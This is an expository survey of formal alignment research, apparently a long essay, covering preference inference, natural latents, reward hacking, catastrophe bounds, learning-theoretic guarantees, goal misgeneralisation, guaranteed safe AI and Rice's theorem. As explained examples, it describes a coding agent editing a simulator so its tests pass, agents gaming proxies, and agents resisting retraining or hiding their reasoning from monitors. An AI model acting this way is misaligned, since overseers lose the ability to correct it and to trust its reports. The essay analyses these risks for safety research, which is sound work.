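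The AI that switches treatments at 0.75 could have a false belief, a different goal or a faulty way of making decisions, and it would make the same choices in each case. It might wrongly believe that treatment B cures 65% of patients. It might know the true cure rates but count treatment A's side effects as equivalent to 15 fewer cures per 100 patients. Or it might know the rates and care only about cures, but have a bias towards its usual treatment.

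Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the last two are impossible to separate without further assumptions. They had in mind an AI that learns what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goal, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. Their first theorem is:

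*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.*

To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

An assistant that acts on such a guess could do a lot of damage. Suppose it has to press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person it serves, and has no idea which is better. If it always presses the same one, it could lose 2 compared with the better choice. Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. Everitt and colleagues proved the general form of this result: whatever an agent does, there is some reward function for which its regret (the expected loss compared with the best choice) is at least half the worst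 possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. Take someone who plans to exercise every evening but stays on the sofa. Most people would say that this person wants to be fit and lacks willpower. Other explanations fit equally well:

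- The person has no goals and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person hates everything they do, and always picks the option they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Suppose a person's complete policy takes a billion bits to describe. Any planner and reward function that together produce this policy must also take nearly a billion bits to describe, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. Each of the odd explanations consists of the policy plus a short instruction, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The sensible explanation must also record which of the person's actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer.

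The opposite goal can also explain the person's behavior. If a planner p with reward function R produces the policy, then a planner that negates its reward function and then plans as p does will produce the same policy when given −R. The two descriptions differ in length by only a few symbols, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants to be healthy and often fails from someone who wants to be ill and often fails.

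The first theorem is exact, but the result about simplicity is only partly formal. It refers to a "reasonable" explanation of human behaviour, which nobody has defined, and to a "reasonable" programming language. The language has to be restricted because someone could design one in which the correct explanation is the single symbol 0. That doesn't seem a promising way around the result, since such a language would already contain the answer. The argument is decisive against one research plan, which was to give a learning system enough data about people and a general preference for simplicity, and let it work out their values.

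### Adding assumptions about how people decide

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore have to assume something about the planner. They usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is its value to them. If a smoker accepts 73% of the cigarettes they are offered, researchers using this method would infer that the smoker values smoking about 1 unit more than refusing, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. The method works when people's mistakes are random. But if the smoker wants to quit and keeps giving in, the method counts the habit as evidence of a preference for smoking, and more data strengthen that mistaken conclusion.

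Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as valuing the near future too highly, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This handles only the biases that the modeller thought to include. Another approach treats apparent mistakes as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard in practice, and that it assumes people's main goal is roughly reproductive success, which it isn't.

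They suggest adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about goals or planners that observation can't supply. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. That seems right, but it makes the theorem's lesson harder to apply to AI systems, because people's shared sense of what counts as a mistake comes from long experience with other people and may be a poor guide to a language model.

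Developers have an AI system's weights and a record of its training, evidence that nobody has about a person. The theorem doesn't cover this evidence, but someone using it would still have to decide which part of the network counts as the goal and which part as the procedure for pursuing it. The reward used in training doesn't identify the goal, because a system can learn a goal that matches the reward in training but diverges from it in new situations.

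### Concepts that two minds must share

A correct account of an AI's beliefs and goals would be of little use if people couldn't understand its terms. Two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal variables, so nothing guarantees that an AI's concepts correspond to human ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when a translation must exist. A *latent variable* is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Given two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, they call a latent variable *natural* if it meets two conditions:

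1. *Mediation*: once its value is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it explains everything the two parts have in common.
2. *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is an example. It can be measured accurately from any small region, and once it is known, the molecules in one region carry almost no further information about those in a distant one.

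Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, exactly when hers is natural. Bob's variable must capture anything X₁ and X₂ share, and if Alice's is natural, redundancy means that they share its value. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable. If Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ each reveal it on their own, which is the redundancy condition.

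Few real concepts meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem also has an approximate form. If Bob's variable fails mediation by at most ε bits, and either part alone leaves at most ε′ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most ε + 2ε′ bits of uncertainty about hers. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most tosses were heads, then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals the majority in the first, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

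The theorem can also guarantee almost nothing. Suppose Alice's concept is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, and each part of the world indicates it correctly 90% of the time. Observing one part then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the concept. The theorem allows Bob's variable to leave 0.94 bits, barely less than the 1 bit of uncertainty without any information.

### What a translation guarantees

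The theorem implies that if a human concept is natural, an AI that predicts the same things must have enough information to express it, but the AI may also have concepts that people lack. Recovering the human concept from the AI's model may also be impractical, because entropy measures information, not computing time. Suppose Alice's concept is the smallest prime factor of a huge number that Bob's model stores. Her concept is a function of that number, but it may be infeasible to calculate.

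Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that concepts converge in practice. Children learn new words from a few examples, and researchers find representations of familiar concepts in neural networks. Different networks also seem to develop similar representations. This evidence makes the theory attractive but doesn't test it. Testing it would require finding a variable inside a trained network and measuring how well it meets the two conditions, and *Natural Latents* contains no such experiment.

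Nayebi reaches a related conclusion from agents' behavior. If an agent sees only part of its environment but bets well on what will happen next, its memory has to differ between situations that call for clearly different bets. This result describes something inside the agent, though not how the memory stores the difference. Under further assumptions, two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tasks must draw the same distinctions, though they may encode them differently. Nayebi adds that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes a distinction its tasks never test. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, which Levine mentions as another approach to the same question, concerns how an agent's concepts emerge from the state it uses to make predictions. Wentworth and Lorell instead start with two given parts of the world and ask whether a particular concept is natural for them.

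In the guarded diamond example, an approximate translation can miss the cases where someone has faked the evidence. Suppose Alice's concept is "the diamond is in the vault", and the two parts of the world are a camera picture and a reading from a scale under the diamond. If each misleads her once in a thousand cases, each leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about her concept, so the theorem guarantees a translation to within 0.023 bits. But Bob could satisfy mediation by using the camera picture as his concept. His concept would then agree with Alice's 99.9% of the time, and the exceptions would include every case in which a thief or the AI guard had successfully faked the picture.

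## When optimising a proxy is guaranteed to serve the real goal

Rewarding an AI guard for what the camera shows can go wrong even if the picture matches the contents of the vault 99.9% of the time. Training favours whatever scores well, and a faked picture of the diamond scores as well as a real one. Developers face this problem constantly because they can reward only what they can measure. They would like to know when doing well on a measure also achieves what they intended.

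People had this trouble with measures long before AI. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, goes back to Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective, and a program that went round in circles collecting bonus items in a boat-racing game instead of following the course. Researchers call this problem *reward hacking* when it occurs in a system that learns from numerical rewards. The same problem is why Wentworth wanted definitions that hold up under hard optimisation.

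### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues looked for a guarantee that wouldn't depend on how training searches for better behaviour. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward function, and let Ĵ(π) be what it earns under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

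A proxy and a true goal form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no change does this, the pair is *unhackable*, and a developer can let training raise the proxy by any route without lowering the true value.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable,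 because it ranks the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above the last one alone.

These examples assume that the robot never chooses at random. Now suppose an agent has three possible actions:

| Action | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |

No switch from one action to another raises the proxy and lowers the true value, but the pair becomes hackable once the agent may randomise. An agent that picks C 75% of the time and A 25% of the time has a proxy value of 1.75 and a true value of 2.5. If it switches to always picking B, the proxy rises to 2 and the true value falls to 2.

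Skalse and colleagues proved that this nearly always happens:

*Over the set of all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.*

The reason is geometric. Each mixture of A, B and C is a point in a triangle. Mixtures with the same proxy value lie on a straight line, and so do mixtures with the same true value. Unless the two families of lines are parallel, they cross inside the triangle, and from a crossing the agent can move to a mixture with a higher proxy value and a lower true value. The argument extends to long tasks because total reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

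The theorem also applies if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. For example, an agent that picks C 99% of the time and A 1% of the time has a proxy value of 1.99 and a true value of 2.98. Switching to B raises the proxy value by 0.01 but lowers the true value by 0.98.

The result is very different for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If the set contains at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies with different values first tie, before any pair has swapped places in the ranking. In the table, lowering the value of C from 3 to 2 produces such a tie. However, some environments may allow few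 simplifications of this kind. In one environment with two states and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could ignore the difference between only one particular pair of policies. Ignoring any further difference made all four equal.

### What a hackable proxy proves

The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training would take it. Suppose the agent in the table starts with equal chances of A, B and C, and training moves probability towards actions with a higher proxy reward. B and C earn the same proxy reward, so their chances stay equal, and the agent ends up picking each half the time. Its true value rises from 2 to 2.5, even though the proxy is hackable.

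Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts any disagreement, even over behaviour the agent would never discover. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, which would be a policy with low proxy value and high true value. They suggest ignoring small losses, or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to run into it. Ignoring small losses wouldn't help in the example where the agent loses 0.98. Weighting would help, but it requires the knowledge about training that the definition was meant to make unnecessary.

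*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem differently, by applying the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the current proxy. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether the trained system is worse than the one they started with.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim follows from the theorem, but the second doesn't, as the table shows. The theorem does rule out a guarantee based only on comparing two reward functions. Any useful guarantee has to restrict the possible policies or specify how, and how far, training optimises. How often hacking occurs is an empirical question. Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies and found hacking in five of nine settings.

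### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about the optimiser, that the agent knows its environment and always picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. It also assumes that rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about, and that the designer fixes the proxy before knowing what the environment makes possible.

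Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. One is V₀, the best expected true value of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is V̄, the best expected true value when a fully capable agent optimises a reward function that carries no information about either. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody would want. They assume that V̄ is much lower than V₀. They choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ/2 and V₀, where σ measures how much the results of optimising an uninformed reward vary, and call any performance below V† catastrophic.

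For an electricity company's coding agent, V₀ is the value of running the grid as people do now. If the company rewards the agent for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests, the agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edit the simulator so the tests still pass. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since random changes to the code would probably never get past review.

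The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2).

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D(a ‖ b) is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. It is roughly a × log₂(1/b) bits when b is very small.

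A simple case shows why p matters. Suppose outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and the environment makes just one group attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will bring about whichever attainable outcome the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group. The designer therefore has to supply the information for a safe choice about 1,000 times.

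The bound can be modest or large, depending on the values assumed. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, a safe proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is more than people could type in, but far less than the text developers use to train a language model, some of which is about what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures, with terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But a terabyte is their guess at how much information it takes to describe an outcome completely, whereas D measures how much it takes to pick out some safe outcome. For D to reach a terabyte with V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Assuming a value that small is much stronger than assuming that optimising an unrelated goal almost always ends badly.

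The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, and rewards are equal within a group but independent across groups. Here p refers to the group that is easiest to bring about. They argue that p could stay as small as before, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But if one broad group, such as "the AI does nothing and life goes on", were attainable in almost every environment, 1/p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. The theorem is well posed, but how much it should worry a developer depends mostly on how human preferences generalise, which nobody has measured in these terms.

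Their last theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, some combination of a proxy and a limit on optimisation does better than V₀, however few bits the designer can supply. The limit penalises the agent for moving away from those policies, and developers already use similar penalties when they train language models. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and a limit that is too loose leads to catastrophe again. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens if the designer keeps correcting the proxy, or if a trained system stops learning before release, as most do.

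### Many requirements instead of one objective

In *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with a large collection of proxies. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. One model might predict more accurately than another where people drive on a wide road but respond worse to rare hazards. It can still have the better average score, because wide roads are so common. They would give each hazard its own requirement, which a model could not offset by doing better on wide roads.

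In their framework, *Aligned-PAC learning*, a requirement consists of a loss function ℓ that scores mistakes, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. An overall distribution T generates the requirements. The aim is to find a system h that minimises

Pr[ average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ ], for (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

This is the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement. Training uses some of the requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask whether success on those extends to the rest. This makes alignment a question about generalisation, which learning theory has studied for decades.

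Their strongest results are about testing a finished system. With losses between 0 and 1, a tester can draw 600 fresh requirements and check each on 35 fresh examples. If the system violates more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1, it has at most a 5% chance of passing every check. The test takes 21,000 examples in total and works for any system, however complicated. The number of requirements needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate being tested for, so testing for a rate of one in a million takes about 6 million requirements. They also define a *mis-alignment gap*, the average squared violation over all requirements minus the average over the training ones. Estimating this gap to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² fresh requirements, and they prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

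Another theorem covers a method that trains a model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the requirements that the latest model satisfies least well. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it is used. The theorem guarantees that this mixture meets every *training* requirement on average, provided that some single model satisfies almost all requirements with room to spare and that ordinary training comes close to the best model for every weighting. Individual models in the mixture may still violate requirements badly. With 1,000 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the guarantee at 95% confidence requires training about 32,000 models.

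The theorem doesn't cover requirements that the learner hasn't seen. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this the principal open question, and it is the question developers started with. The framework makes the question precise for a given T, but someone still has to choose a T that represents what people want. A thousand near-duplicate requirements could leave out something essential. An AI system could propose requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the system being tested. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that the gap between what is tested and what people want can vanish in mathematics, where a sound proof checker tests for exactly what the user wants if the formal statement is the intended one.

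### Guarantees for a world the learner can't fully describe

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme also starts from learning theory, but seeks guarantees about agents that keep acting and learning. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* gives an overview of its problems and results. Kosoy argues that nobody can trust a system to infer the right goal from data without a theorem about how it generalises. Such a theorem usually bounds the agent's regret relative to the best policy. The programme's ultimate aim, according to Kosoy's funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, is to prove that methods of aligning AI work under clearly stated assumptions.

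Most regret bounds assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, a condition called *realizability*. This is a poor assumption for an agent in a world that contains other agents as complex as itself. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice faces an opponent she has ruled out.

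*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, deals with this by letting hypotheses be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, which leaves open whatever the hypothesis can't describe. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set.

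Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two machines. The first pays 1 with a probability that an opponent sets each round, anywhere between 40% and 90%. The second pays 1 with probability 50%. The agent has to learn these facts by playing. Someone who knew them, but not the opponent's choices, could guarantee an average of 0.5 a round by always choosing the second machine, whereas the first might average only 0.4. Regret after T rounds is 0.5T minus the agent's expected total winnings. Because this benchmark assumes the worst case, the agent incurs no regret for failing to use the first machine when the opponent sets its probability above 50%.

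Kosoy and Pathak prove that a learner with a practical running time can keep regret of this kind to about √T over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000. Their proof covers a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about average outcomes. A simpler version of their learner keeps a region of outcomes it treats as possible, chooses the action with the best worst case within that region, and plays it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists for them.

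Kosoy and Pathak describe this as a small step. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a broader class of decision problems. The practical running time matters because much earlier theory was about idealised agents that no computer could run. *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes finding guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware.

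This theorem still falls short of solving alignment in two ways. First, the learner already knows the reward function, so the theorem doesn't address how an agent could learn what people want. Kosoy's proposal for that, *Physicalist Superimitation*, remains hypothetical. Some of the programme's conjectures also need correcting. In the discussion under the 2023 overview, a reader suggested changing a utility function in situations that the best policy never reaches, and the reply was that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. Second, every round of this game starts afresh. Making 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds is acceptable only if none has permanent effects.

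### Wyeth's argument about the core of the problem

Cole Wyeth, who also works on the theory of agents, argued in 2026 that permanent mistakes are at the centre of alignment. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can write down exactly how a machine should relate to the person it serves. If the definition is "obey whoever uses this terminal", the machine could obey itself by taking over the terminal.
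2. The machine therefore has to learn this relationship, and learning is fragile. A program that recognises cats in indoor photographs may fail on pictures from a drone. Engineers normally deal with such failures by finding them and training again.
3. What a person wants is much harder to learn than what a cat looks like. The machine may have to act, observe and explore, so it has to become competent before it has finished learning.
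4. A competent agent with a partly wrong goal has a reason to interfere with further training, which stops people from correcting the mistake.

This answers the common objection that a machine clever enough to resist correction would also be clever enough to know what we want. The machine might learn what we want too late, or know it and not care. Wyeth adds that theorems about general reinforcement learning are discouraging, because in some environments an agent can't explore enough to guarantee the best long-run behaviour without risking disaster.

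Step 3 seems the weakest, because language models learn a great deal about human preferences from text before they act at all. One reader made a related point about step 1, that ordinary language can specify what people want far more compactly than a formula can, and that developers can simply write their principles down. However, further training may shift the model's understanding of those words towards whatever earns reward. Another reader objected that evolution has produced animals that die for their relatives, so the right incentives can produce complete devotion. That supports the possibility of alignment, which Wyeth accepts, but evolution could continue after its failures died out.

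Wyeth also considers ways to avoid the trap. Systems that only predict may have less reason to interfere, but they are less useful. Reading an agent's thoughts could reveal a bad plan early, but it would also give the agent a reason to make its thoughts unreadable. Wyeth doesn't prove any of this, and wanted an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety but didn't have one. The question isn't yet well posed, though it would be decisive if someone could state it precisely.

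### The coin at the end of the level

Even with a correct reward, an agent may learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right. It had learned to move right rather than to reach the coin, because both behaviours earned the same reward in training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

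Levine reduces this to a problem small enough to state exactly, listed as MAIS-08. The game takes place on a line, and two policies fit the training data perfectly, "move right" and "go to the coin". A two-layer neural network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. In a fraction ε of training episodes, the coin's position is random. The problem is to find the probability, over the network's random starting weights, that the trained network moves right in a test position where the two policies call for different moves. The answer should be a function of ε, the network's width and how the input encodes the game.

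For linear policies the answer is known, and it depends on the encoding, not on the starting weights. Suppose the input consists of the coin's distance d to the right of the agent and a constant c, and the policy moves right when w₁d + w₂c is positive. With ε = 0, d is 1 or more in every training example and the correct move is always "right". Gradient descent then brings the ratio w₁ : w₂ towards 1 : c, whatever the starting weights. If the coin is now k steps to the agent's left, the policy still moves right whenever k is less than c². With c = 3 it walks away from a coin up to eight steps to its left, but with c = 0.5 it always goes to the coin. If training includes even a few episodes with the coin one step to the left, the policy eventually learns to go to the coin for either value of c.

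For ordinary networks of finite width, the problem still seems to be open at every value of ε, including zero, even when the network has just two hidden neurons. The problem is nearly well posed, and a solver only has to fix details such as the distribution of starting weights and the length of training. A solution would let researchers calculate in advance which of two goals training will produce and how many varied examples it takes to change the result. To do this for a language model, they would also need a list of the goals that fit its training data, which nobody has.

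## Whether a system can be proved safe, and proofs that it cannot

A developer who can't predict which goal a system will learn might still prove that the finished system never does certain things, whatever its goal. This is the most direct way to turn "this AI is safe" into mathematics. Some researchers are working towards such proofs, and others have published theorems that seem to rule them out.

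### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a better structural theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. They don't expect testing alone to make AI that safe. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

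Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
2. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can remain a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish what its outputs will do. The world model must cover every effect that matters to the specification, and its designers should make conservative assumptions where they are unsure. For instance, nobody can predict exactly how a pedestrian will move, so the model can include a set of possible movements, and the proof must hold for all of them.

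A speed limiter for a car shows what such a proof provides. A computer reads the car's speed ten times a second and can cut the engine. The specification is that the speed never exceeds 30 metres per second. In the world model, the car gains at most 3 metres per second each second with the engine on, and never speeds up with the engine off. It can therefore gain at most 0.3 metres per second between readings, so the limiter cuts the engine whenever a reading is above 29.7.

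The proof is by induction. Suppose the car is within the limit at one reading. If its speed is 29.7 or less, it can reach at most 30 by the next reading. If its speed is above 29.7, the engine is off and the speed doesn't rise. So a car that starts within the limit stays within it forever. The proof covers every driver and every journey in the model, which no amount of test driving could do.

But a real car can speed up with its engine off, for example down a steep hill. If gravity adds 0.5 metres per second each second, a car doing 30 will be doing 35 ten seconds later, although the limiter has worked as designed. An engineer could add such hills to the model, let the limiter brake, and lower the threshold to 29.65. The new proof would assume that the brakes are stronger than the pull of the hill, which may be false on ice. It would still assume that the speedometer is accurate. If it reads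 2% low, the car is doing about 30.6 when the computer reads 30.

A better model wouldn't fix the specification. The limiter would allow a speed of 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) outside a school, and it might stop a driver from accelerating out of the way of a lorry.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least

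(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An hour of driving has 36,000 readings. If ε is one in a million, the bound is 96.5% for one hour but only 70% for ten hours. For the bound to reach 99.9% over ten hours, ε would have to be below about 3 in a billion. The bound is pessimistic, because an error in the model doesn't always lead to an accident. But ε can't be derived from the proof, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about real cars and roads.

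### Whether anyone can write the model and the specification

Critics argue that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. The first of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee appropriately. This is true, but for an AI that deals with whole economies, the remaining guarantee might be too weak to use.

Their second reply is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require sufficiently accurate models to be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

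Their third reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This seems right, and it's a good reason to write assumptions down even when no proof follows. However, it doesn't show that anyone can write down enough of them to prove what a developer wants to know.

Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) gives an example of a fact that no model could contain. A company uses an AI to improve how a drug binds to a protein, which seems harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes useful for making a weapon. Whether the AI's help was safe depended on a pathogen that didn't exist when the AI gave it.

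The specification is also difficult to write. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is hard to define, for much the same reasons as "catastrophic" in the earlier inequality. They expect AI systems to help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts give different answers. They also suggest starting with narrow properties that are easier to state, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a proof could be valuable even if nobody ever defines "harm", but it would apply only to the synthesiser and not to the AI that tries to use it.

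### What became of the British programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), first led by Dalrymple. As Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

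Both the plan and the goal have since changed. In November 2025 ARIA dropped a track that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive without its help. ARIA moved the track's £18 million to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

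The programme later cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get an equally dangerous model without one. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

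The programme has mostly produced groundwork so far. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many finished and ongoing mathematical projects meant to contribute to a single definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and modelled the chain mathematically. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids. None of these is a safety guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

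The programme's leaders changed its direction mainly in response to faster AI progress and the politics of deployment, so the change is weak evidence against the mathematics. But Ammann agrees with the critics about where the difficulty lies. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore also paying for tools that help people examine those specifications and assumptions.

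### Rice's theorem

The best-known negative result is much older than the alignment problem. In 1953 Henry Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program does, and not on how somebody wrote it. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem is:

*For every non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.*

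The argument for alignment starts from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a company has an alignment checker that is always right. For any program P, the company could take a system A that is known to be aligned and build a new system that responds to every request by first running P until it stops and then answering as A would. The new system gives the same answers as A if P stops, and never answers anyone if P doesn't.

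If a system that never answers counts as misaligned, we could use the checker's verdict on the new system to determine whether P stops. Turing showed that no method can do this in general, so the checker can't exist. If a system that never answers counts as aligned, the same argument works with a misaligned system in place of A.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to the language models that companies release, because these process a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. In principle, someone could check such a model by trying every input. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments, far more than any computer could try.

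A more important reply is that engineers don't need to judge every program. They can choose to build programs that are easy to prove things about. For example, a programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of repetitions will always write programs that stop, despite Turing's result. A developer could likewise run only systems that come with a proof, and accept that this rules out some safe systems too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing neural networks, or their most important parts, with ordinary code that an AI writes and a verifier checks. They also suggest extracting the algorithm that a network has learned and rewriting it as code.

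Nobody knows whether code of this kind can do everything a large language model does, and Rice's theorem doesn't address that question. Because of the theorem, a regulator who planned to certify any submitted AI system with one test that is always right should instead require developers to supply a proof for their own design.

### Two barriers to certifying alignment

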